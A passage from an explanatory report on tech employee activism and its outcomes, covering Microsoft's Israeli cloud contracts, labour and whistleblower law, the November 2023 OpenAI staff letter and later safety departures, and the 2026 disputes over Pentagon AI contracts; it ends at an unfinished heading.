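| August 20 | Police arrest 18 people at a protest camp on the campus |
| August 26 | Seven protesters, two of them current employees, occupy the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismisses four employees over that month's protests |
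| September 25 | Microsoft cuts off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry |

The timing suggests that journalism, more than protest, led Microsoft to cut off the services. Fifteen months of petitions and disruptions had not led it to cut any, and in May it was still saying it had found no evidence of harm. It ordered a new review nine days after the Guardian's story and cut off the services about six weeks later. Smith told staff that the review had supported parts of the reporting, and he thanked the newspaper.

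Thanking a newspaper was also safer than thanking protesters, since it wouldn't encourage the next sit-in. Pressure from the press and from staff partly overlapped, because the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on people inside the company. The public campaign had already brought Azure's role in Gaza into the news before they published, and the August arrests kept it there while lawyers did the review.

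Unlike the protests, the story gave Microsoft evidence that a customer had probably broken its rules. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and much of the data was in the Netherlands, so keeping the customer could have caused legal trouble in Europe. Microsoft also gave up fairly little by granting part of the demand. It kept its other Israeli contracts, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

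It was therefore a partial concession, and staff protest alone probably wouldn't have won it. Nimbus is some evidence for this, since protests against it had gone on longer without an equivalent exposé or a concession, but the Nimbus contract was also harder to leave. It is less clear whether the journalism would have been enough by itself, because employees who object to a contract have more reason to leak documents about it.

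### The end of Google's weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In their place, it promised human oversight and consistency with widely accepted principles of international law. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

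An outsider who found a weapons contract could have shown that Google had broken its old pledge. The new wording permits such a contract if Google considers the oversight appropriate. By the test for telling a concession from a statement, the change reversed part of the concession that the Maven protesters had won less than seven years earlier.

The restrictions and dismissals may have made managers less afraid of a revolt. But refusing military work also meant losing more business than before. In late 2024 Meta opened its models to the US military, Anthropic began supplying defence agencies through Palantir, and OpenAI formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. The Alphabet Workers Union criticised Google for changing the policy without asking its staff, but no protest as large as the one over Maven followed.

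### When US law protects a protest

Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The National Labor Relations Act makes an exception for workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Crain describes the test as three questions, which often overlap in practice: whether the workers acted together or tried to, whether they were trying to improve their own position as employees, and whether they lost protection by being disloyal or breaking the law.

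Protests about how customers use a product usually fail on the second question. Nurses may be protected when they complain about their own staffing levels, but not when they complain only about patients' welfare. School bus drivers who raise concerns about children's safety are protected only if they are also worried about their own safety or pay. A federal appeals court refused to protect newspaper reporters who campaigned against their publisher's interference in the news, because editorial policy wasn't one of their working conditions.

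Employees' duty of loyalty to their employer can also be an obstacle for protesters. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes, partly because the leaflets didn't mention their pay dispute. Crain points out that it is odd to apply this ruling to Google's protesters, who thought they were upholding the company's stated mission. She concludes that Google would undoubtedly have won its case if the workers hadn't also been trying to form a union.

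These rules suggest how the law would probably treat some typical demands:

| Demand | Protection | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel a military contract | Unlikely | It concerns the company's customers |
| Slow down AI development to protect the public | Unlikely | It concerns the direction of the business |
| Let staff decline military work without punishment | Arguable | It concerns their duties as well as the customer |
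| Stop recording staff's keystrokes | Likely | It concerns working conditions |
| Reinstate a colleague dismissed for union organising | Likely | It concerns the right to organise |

Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Since 1939 the Supreme Court has denied protection to workers who seize an employer's premises, although the NLRB has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages there. Workers who refuse one part of their job while drawing full pay also generally lose protection, which is a problem for engineers who object to a single project. The act doesn't cover supervisors.

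The clearest recent guidance concerns the Microsoft vigil. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the general counsel's lawyers advised in July 2026 that Microsoft had acted lawfully. The organisers' invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to the petition, and one of the petition's demands was about employees' safety. The lawyers considered that connection too indirect to make working conditions an aim of the vigil. They also rejected an argument that the Israeli contracts could eventually affect employees' pay by damaging Microsoft's reputation and then its profits.

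In an article by Redmond (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for employers, welcomed the clearer line between workplace advocacy and political activism. The memo isn't binding, as Decker (2026) noted in *September 4, 2026*. It also accepted that, under the board's 2024 Home Depot decision, a protest can stay protected even if other aims outweigh the one about working conditions. An invitation that made staff safety a real and prominent demand would therefore have had a better chance of protection. Adding such a demand to a political protest probably wouldn't be enough, since the memo also cites a court's warning against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

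Labour law protection for workers' protests may soon narrow. The National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to overturn its Home Depot decision, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). In August 2026 the board allowed Whole Foods to ban "Black Lives Matter" clothing because it found an insufficient link to working conditions, Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026) reports. Republicans now have a 3–1 majority on the board, according to Jackson Lewis. They have also ended rules that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected protests, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A lawyer says in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*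 that the board could decide differently under a future administration.

SpaceX's workers lost access to the board in February 2026, when it gave up oversight of the company, which had dismissed engineers over an open letter criticising Elon Musk. They now come under a different labour law that lacks equivalent protection for collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*.

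### What a union can make a company discuss

A recognised US union can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over products or customers. An employer may agree to discuss those, but Crain notes that workers who strike to make it do so risk dismissal. Silbermann, in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech*, traces this limit on bargaining to Supreme Court decisions that kept managers in control of a business's direction. She argues that some tech workers regard the morality of what they build as one of their working conditions.

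British law sets a narrower minimum for bargaining. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee. If the application succeeds, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win but didn't add product ethics to that list. An employer can agree to bargain over anything else, and a union at Google DeepMind in London would need such an agreement to bargain over military contracts.

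Workers could strike for such an agreement, but British unions can lawfully organise strikes only over disputes that are wholly or mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions and duties. A demand that staff be free to decline military work is more likely to qualify than a demand that the company cancel the contract. After two years in a job, British employees can also challenge an unfair dismissal at a tribunal, an option most American employees lack.

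### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, usually to particular recipients. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Employees who report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law are protected only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute says it isn't clear exactly who counts as a covered employee.

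*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it wouldn't cover most objections to Pentagon contracts. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not open letters or leaks to newspapers.

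The law requires employers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously and to update them every month, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. Directors receive quarterly summaries, except of reports that accuse them. Workers who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

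A safety researcher who tells the state's attorney general that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably have protection, but an engineer at the same company who publishes a letter against selling the model to the army would not. British whistleblower law similarly covers crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, among other things, but not moral objections to a lawful contract.

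### Did dismissals stop the protests?

Dismissing a few people can have a large effect if they are the ones who start protests. In the invented company of 1,000, where thresholds are more exact than real ones ever are, 20 organisers sign first, and the next group joins once 1.5 percent of colleagues have signed. If managers dismiss five organisers beforehand, the other 15 are still just over 1.5 percent of the remaining staff, and the letter reaches 445 names. If they dismiss six, it stops at 14. But if those dismissals anger one colleague into signing, the total returns to 15 and the letter reaches 445 again.

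Some evidence suggests that dismissals deterred protest. Between 2019 and 2025, no known protest by Google staff over a government contract attracted anywhere near as many signatures as the nearly 5,000 against Maven. Spiers saw fellow organisers leave, and the first Nimbus letter was anonymous because people feared for their jobs. LeClercq (2025) argues in *Labor Strife and Peace* that US law gives employers many opportunities to dismiss non-union protesters, even though such conflict helps build solidarity at work.

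Besides the dismissals, Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made all its staff easier to frighten. Israel's war in Gaza also divided staff far more than Andy Rubin's exit package had, so fewer would have signed petitions even without that fear.

Gebru's departure drew thousands of protest signatures within weeks, and Google's response to the Nimbus sit-ins didn't prevent a similar campaign from starting at Microsoft a month later. Microsoft's own dismissals in October 2024 preceded a year of bolder but not bigger protests by a small group whose members were willing to lose their jobs. No known mass walkout followed.

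The difference may depend on whether other employees could imagine the same thing happening to them. Many researchers at Google published papers and could picture a manager blocking one of theirs, whereas few employees anywhere expected to stage a sit-in in an executive's office. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and it doesn't account for letters that employees never wrote because they had seen what happened to colleagues.

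An employer that dismisses a protester also loses its main means of pressure, the threat of dismissal. Some of the people Microsoft dismissed kept organising from outside the company, which could still call the police on them.

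## OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 and the safety dissent of 2024

In November 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the board to resign. Even the Google walkout of 2018 involved only about a fifth of that company's employees.

Unusually, a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The non-profit's board had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to serve investors. One of the board's few real powers was to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

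### Five days

The board used that power on Friday, November 17, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the directors voted 4–0, relying partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board didn't show the report to the staff. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat the same day and quit, and three senior researchers then quit too.

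By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, were drawing up papers for a new company that would take in anyone who left OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the plan in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). On Sunday Altman negotiated with the board for his return. The talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

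News of Microsoft's move appeared at 12:17am Pacific time on Monday and news of the staff letter at 6:49am, according to timestamps in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Since the letter mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, the organisers probably finished it overnight and collected about 500 signatures in under seven hours.

| Monday, November 20 | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
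| First reports, early morning | 505 | 66% |
| 11:45am | More than 650 | 84% |
| 2:11pm | More than 700 | 91% |
| 6:58pm | 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

The first figure comes from Tech Monitor, which put the staff at 700, and the next three from Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Maginative gave no time zone. If its times were Eastern, the total passed 700 about four and a half hours after the first report, and if they were Pacific, about seven and a half. (Some outlets lagged behind. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still had 725 on Tuesday.)

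The signers demanded that the board appoint independent successors, that every director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The letter said they would do this "imminently", but "may" left each of them free to stay. No number of signatures would have bound anyone to leave, so the letter wasn't a conditional pledge.

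The final count comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which also reported that the board was still prepared to test whether staff would really leave. Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, one of the people the letter had suggested. Adam D'Angelo, one of the old directors, kept his seat, but Altman and Brockman didn't regain theirs. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct. The staff had won a full concession on Altman's job and a partial one on the board.

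### Why almost everyone signed

Microsoft's offer removed most of what employees would usually lose by resigning. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and the promise was serious. Nadella testified that taking on Altman's team could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. The chief executive of Salesforce also publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

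Employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to close in early December. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale therefore gave staff who held shares a reason to sign the letter, although owning shares usually discourages tech workers from upsetting their employer.

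Senior people were among the first 505 to sign, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and for two days the interim chief executive. People deciding whether to sign a protest letter usually worry about how managers will react, but these managers had already signed, so it was riskier to hold back. Sutskever's signature was also news in Lohmann's sense, because he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

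Everybody could also follow the number of signatures, which reporters posted through the day. Staff posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", under their own names, as Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* describes. This made the extent of support common knowledge among the company's 770 people within hours.

The organisers had help that the Maven protesters did not. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This all happened in one weekend, so nobody can say how many people would have signed without Microsoft's offer or the share sale. The speed of the cascade is also poor evidence of how fast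 OpenAI's staff would turn against their managers, since most managers wanted them to sign.

### What 747 signatures say about opinion

Some people signed under pressure. In December 2023 Business Insider reported, citing unnamed employees, that colleagues had pressed staff to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She was on the losing side and had an interest in saying so, but the fear would have been reasonable, because by Monday night only 23 people hadn't signed and Altman looked likely to come back.

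These are good conditions for preference falsification. Kuran's model shows how much it could inflate a total like this one. In the simplest version of his sums, the reputational reward for signing is just S, the share of colleagues expected to sign, and the reward for honesty is just x, the person's private support for the letter. The person signs if

S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x)

which simplifies to x > 1 − S. At 505 signatures, or 66 percent, everyone whose support is above 0.34 signs. At 700 it takes only 0.09. A person at 0.2, who would vote against the letter in a secret ballot, holds out at 505 signatures and gives in at 650.

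The example shows that the last 200 signatures are much weaker evidence of support than the first 200, which people added overnight with less idea of how many others would sign. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show that many people at OpenAI were in that position.

Even sincere signers may not have been endorsing Altman, since they could think that he was a bad chief executive and that losing him this way would be worse. Murati testified in 2026 that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, yet she had wanted him to stay because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), but he stood by having written the report.

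### Why the board gave way

Microsoft's offer influenced the board as well as the staff. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, and that it "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. If the directors had held out and the threat had been real, they would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, while the people who knew how to build its models worked for Microsoft, which had no obligation to the mission. In the cost model, the offer raised the disruption cost by making a mass departure believable, and it reduced what the board could hope to preserve by resisting.

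Investors were partly responsible for Altman's return. They were preparing legal action, and Nadella admitted in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. But investors had already pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and the board still refused to reinstate him on Sunday night. It reversed that decision only after the staff letter. This suggests the staff's threat was necessary, though Microsoft's offer came within hours of it, so their effects can't really be separated.

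### Did it help or harm safety?

The most complete cascade in the history of tech workers' protests overturned the decision to remove Altman, made by the OpenAI board charged with protecting the company's mission. McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But that structure didn't protect the board from pressure by employees, who also held shares. They therefore shared the investors' interest in Altman's return, and the board couldn't run the company without them.

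One reading is that this made AI less safe. The board had tried to hold Altman to account, and most of the directors lost their seats as a result. OpenAI's chief scientist accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AI. The new directors came mainly from business. Nadella said of the candidates he had proposed that he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. After November, any board that wanted to remove Altman over safety would have to expect a staff revolt.

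The other reading is that the staff prevented something worse. If hundreds of people had moved to Microsoft, they would have built similar models with no non-profit above them, and others would have gone to rival labs. The board had also explained itself so badly that employees couldn't judge whether safety was at issue. Shear said the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Some people who worry about AI would defend that position, but it was never likely to persuade the staff. The investigation found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, who still chairs the board, argued at the trial that the company's later ability to attract investment made the mission more likely to succeed.

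The trial didn't settle this, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. There is fairly strong evidence that the cascade weakened the board as a check on Altman. Whether AI became less safe as a result depends on whether OpenAI's researchers would really have gone to Microsoft and what Microsoft would have done with them, and nobody knows either.

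### The departures of 2024

*OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) observed that six months later staff were no longer united. Sutskever announced on May 14 that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, resigned within hours. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups.

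Leike had posted in November that the board should resign, so some people who worried about safety also sided with the staff. By the time he publicly criticised Altman's priorities, the directors most likely to act on the criticism had left the board.

More people left during the year. Fortune (2024) described a split between researchers committed to the non-profit's original mission and those who wanted to turn the technology into products quickly. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in April, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Campbell left later, after OpenAI closed her team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI.

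None of these people attached a demand to their resignation, so the resignations cannot be judged by whether OpenAI met their demands. Each departure drew attention to the problem but left fewer people inside to press the company about it, as Hirschman's account would predict. OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee at the end of May, but Altman was initially a member.

### The contract terms

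The dissenters' clearest success that year concerned the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. On May 17 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, and he said the equity he was giving up made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

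Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. On May 22 Vox published company documents containing it, some of which carried his signature. In less than a week, OpenAI had conceded almost everything. It told former employees it would not cancel their equity, released them from the promise unless it was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

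### Thirteen names, then more than a hundred

On June 4 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's retreat had made it safer for its former employees to speak, and five of them, including Kokotajlo, signed by name.

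In the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and support open criticism. Companies also wouldn't retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier lab adopted all four principles.

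In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI signed the year's largest safety letter, which urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to write and follow safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm, and protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

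| | Size | Demand | Who decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff letter, November 2023 | 747 of 770 | Reinstate Altman, replace the board | OpenAI's board | Full concession on Altman, partial on the board |
| Contract dispute, May 2024 | A few former employees | Stop using equity to silence leavers | OpenAI's managers | Nearly full concession |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 | Four protections for critics | Several AI companies | Statement only |
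| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | More than 100 | Sign the bill | Governor of California | Veto |

### Why the few won

OpenAI lost little by dropping the contract terms. If Altman was right that the company had never taken anyone's equity, it gave up no revenue, customers or products, only some control over what former staff said. Keeping the threat would have done it more harm. Everyone at OpenAI who held shares would leave some day, so the clause put at risk the equity of the same people who had signed the letter supporting Altman in November, whatever they thought about safety. It would also have given recruits a reason to choose another lab.

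The critics could also prove their case with documents, whereas outsiders can argue indefinitely about whether a company takes safety seriously. Kokotajlo's refusal was hard to dismiss as posturing because he had put most of his family's wealth at risk. But OpenAI changed nothing for weeks after he refused, and acted only once a journalist had the documents. The story also broke in the week Sutskever and Leike left, when reporters were already looking for signs of trouble. As with Microsoft's Israeli contracts, a few insiders and a well-documented article achieved more than a petition with many signatures probably would have.

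The SB 1047 signers were numerous and expert, and many were contradicting their own employers, which should have made them more convincing. But Newsom didn't employ them, so they couldn't delay anything he needed or threaten to leave his staff. He also had to weigh their letter against the interests of companies that matter a great deal to California's economy.

"Right to warn" is a fairer test of the explanation that companies grant the requests that are easiest to meet, because the same 13 people made both easy and hard requests in one letter. Companies acted on the easiest, which was to end agreements that silence critics. OpenAI had mostly done so already, and in July, after public complaints about its own severance agreements, Anthropic said it would not enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns. No company accepted the hardest request, which was to let employees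 publish confidential information when they thought the internal channels had failed.

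## Military use of AI: the letters and union drive of 2026

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Legal experts told Nolan that lawful use can in practice include mass surveillance, because government agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data from brokers and have AI combine it. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, warned his colleagues that weapons which choose their own targets can also be lawful. He tried for two months to stop Google from accepting such a contract, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

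Anthropic's existing contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense officials wanted those limits removed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), the officials threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model, Claude, under the Defense Production Act, or to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which could end its sales to military suppliers. They set a deadline of February 27, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before.

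The Pentagon then applied the label and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, at first claimed that contractors would have to give up Claude even in their civilian work, but backed down. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

There is no sign that Anthropic's staff had to pressure their managers to refuse, so the refusal wasn't a victory for worker pressure. But it gave employees at other companies an example to cite to their own managers, and it showed those managers the consequences a company could face for refusing.

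### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In the days before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter with that title. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They checked that each signer worked at one of the two companies, allowed people to sign anonymously and deleted anonymous signers' personal data so that no list of them could leak. When the letter had just over 450 signers, about half had signed by name, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

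| Date | Google | Share of about 187,000 staff | OpenAI | Share if OpenAI had 10,000 staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday, February 26 | More than 160 | 0.09% | More than 40 | 0.4% |
| Friday, February 27 | 176 | 0.09% | 47 | 0.5% |
| Saturday, February 28 | 573 | 0.31% | 93 | 0.9% |

Friday's count and Google's headcount come from Lee (2026), and Saturday's count comes from Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so the true shares of its staff who signed were higher than the table shows. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10. Even if all 900 signers had worked at Google, they would have been less than half a percent of its staff, compared with about 5 percent for the Maven letter in May 2018.

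Those shares understate how common the objection was among the people who build AI, since most of Google's employees work on other things. But managers could still see that very few people had signed.

The number of Google signers more than tripled between the Friday and Saturday counts. The deadline passed that Friday, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Early signers may have encouraged others, as the cascade models predict, but that news alone could also have caused the increase.

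The signers accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. They thought this could work only while each company was unsure what the other would do, so they wanted to create "shared understanding" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Their reasoning is close to Chwe's argument about common knowledge, applied to two companies instead of two workers.

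It works only if each company would refuse as long as the other did. The information makes no difference to a company that wants the contract whatever its rival does. The letter revealed what some employees thought, but executives made the decision, and they had promised each other nothing. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed, so the Pentagon would have had another supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

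### The unions' letter

On the morning of the deadline, seven worker organisations published a separate statement, their first together. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), they called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and to tell staff about contracts with the immigration agencies. The signers included the Alphabet Workers Union, the campaigns against Google's and Microsoft's Israeli contracts, and a branch of a British union at Google DeepMind.

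Futurism reported that the coalition represented over 700,000 workers. That number is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies, because the organisations signed on their members' behalf and one of the seven, the Communications Workers of America, was a national union with members in many other industries. In March several of the same groups asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

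### OpenAI changes its wording

OpenAI had said that it supported Anthropic's limits and claimed that its own contract protected them. Its staff defended the deal in public. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, saying that the agreement did not permit the Pentagon to analyse bulk data on Americans that was bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do that anyway.

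Other employees publicly questioned the agreement, and at least one senior person resigned over it. Some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

On Monday, March 2, three days after the announcement, OpenAI published new wording. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that the first version had restricted only the use of "private information", which left out data that brokers could sell. In the new version, the Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement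 with the Department of War* (2026).

OpenAI had therefore added the protection that Barak said was already there. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, accepted that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" (TechRadar, *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

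The new surveillance clause has gaps. A lawyer could argue that the word "intentionally" allows surveillance of Americans that happens as a by-product of something else, and the clause doesn't protect foreigners. Outsiders can read it but can't see what happens on a classified network, so they would struggle to tell whether the Pentagon had broken it. Of the letter's two demands, OpenAI partly conceded the one on surveillance and made no change on autonomous weapons.

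It is unclear how much of this the staff achieved. Altman first wrote his explanation of the changes as a message to employees, so he evidently thought they needed an answer. But customers could do more immediate damage, because they could switch to a rival in minutes and the App Store ranking made the shift public.

The concession was also easy for OpenAI to make, because the Pentagon was willing to grant it. Altman approached the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the two sides had agreed on the language by Tuesday but hadn't formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and had reason not to lose OpenAI as well.

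### Turner's attempt to recruit Jeff Dean

Turner had begun with a different aim. In January, after federal officers shot two people dead, he set out to persuade Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He considered a petition, but Google had already ignored a large one. He doubted Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, since AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He decided he needed perhaps ten of those people, or just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

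This applies the theory of the pivotal worker. Turner preferred one person to ten because, if several senior people promised to leave together, managers could offer some of them $15 million to stay. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and stay too.

Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner still thought Dean would want support, and in late February he posted a message about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, where it received more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition asking Dean to resist the demands. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, citing the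 *New York Times*, gives the number as more than 100, perhaps from an earlier count. The signers wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits. Turner later regretted asking for surveillance protections that covered only Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before negotiations began.

In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. As experts working for Anthropic's competitors, they argued that its concerns about the technology were legitimate. Turner had recruited Dean and seven of the other 17 DeepMind signers.

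In a passage Turner quotes, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief had added to their fear that it might pull out again. Workers can therefore make a contract harder to get, even when their own managers don't listen, by making the company look like an unreliable supplier. But the brief could have backfired if Google accepted looser terms to show that the Pentagon could trust it. No public evidence shows which effect was stronger.

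Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and brought a 25-page proposal that included contract language and called for a review body led by Dean. Dean didn't take up the role. Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They never gave him an assessment.

The 2026 effort also had little outside support, whereas more than 700 academics had signed a letter against Maven in 2018. At a Paris conference in February 2026, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, to make a statement. By Turner's account, Russell condemned the Pentagon's threats from the stage, and the association hosting the conference promised to poll its members on a joint statement, but neither the poll nor the joint statement appeared.

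### Google signs

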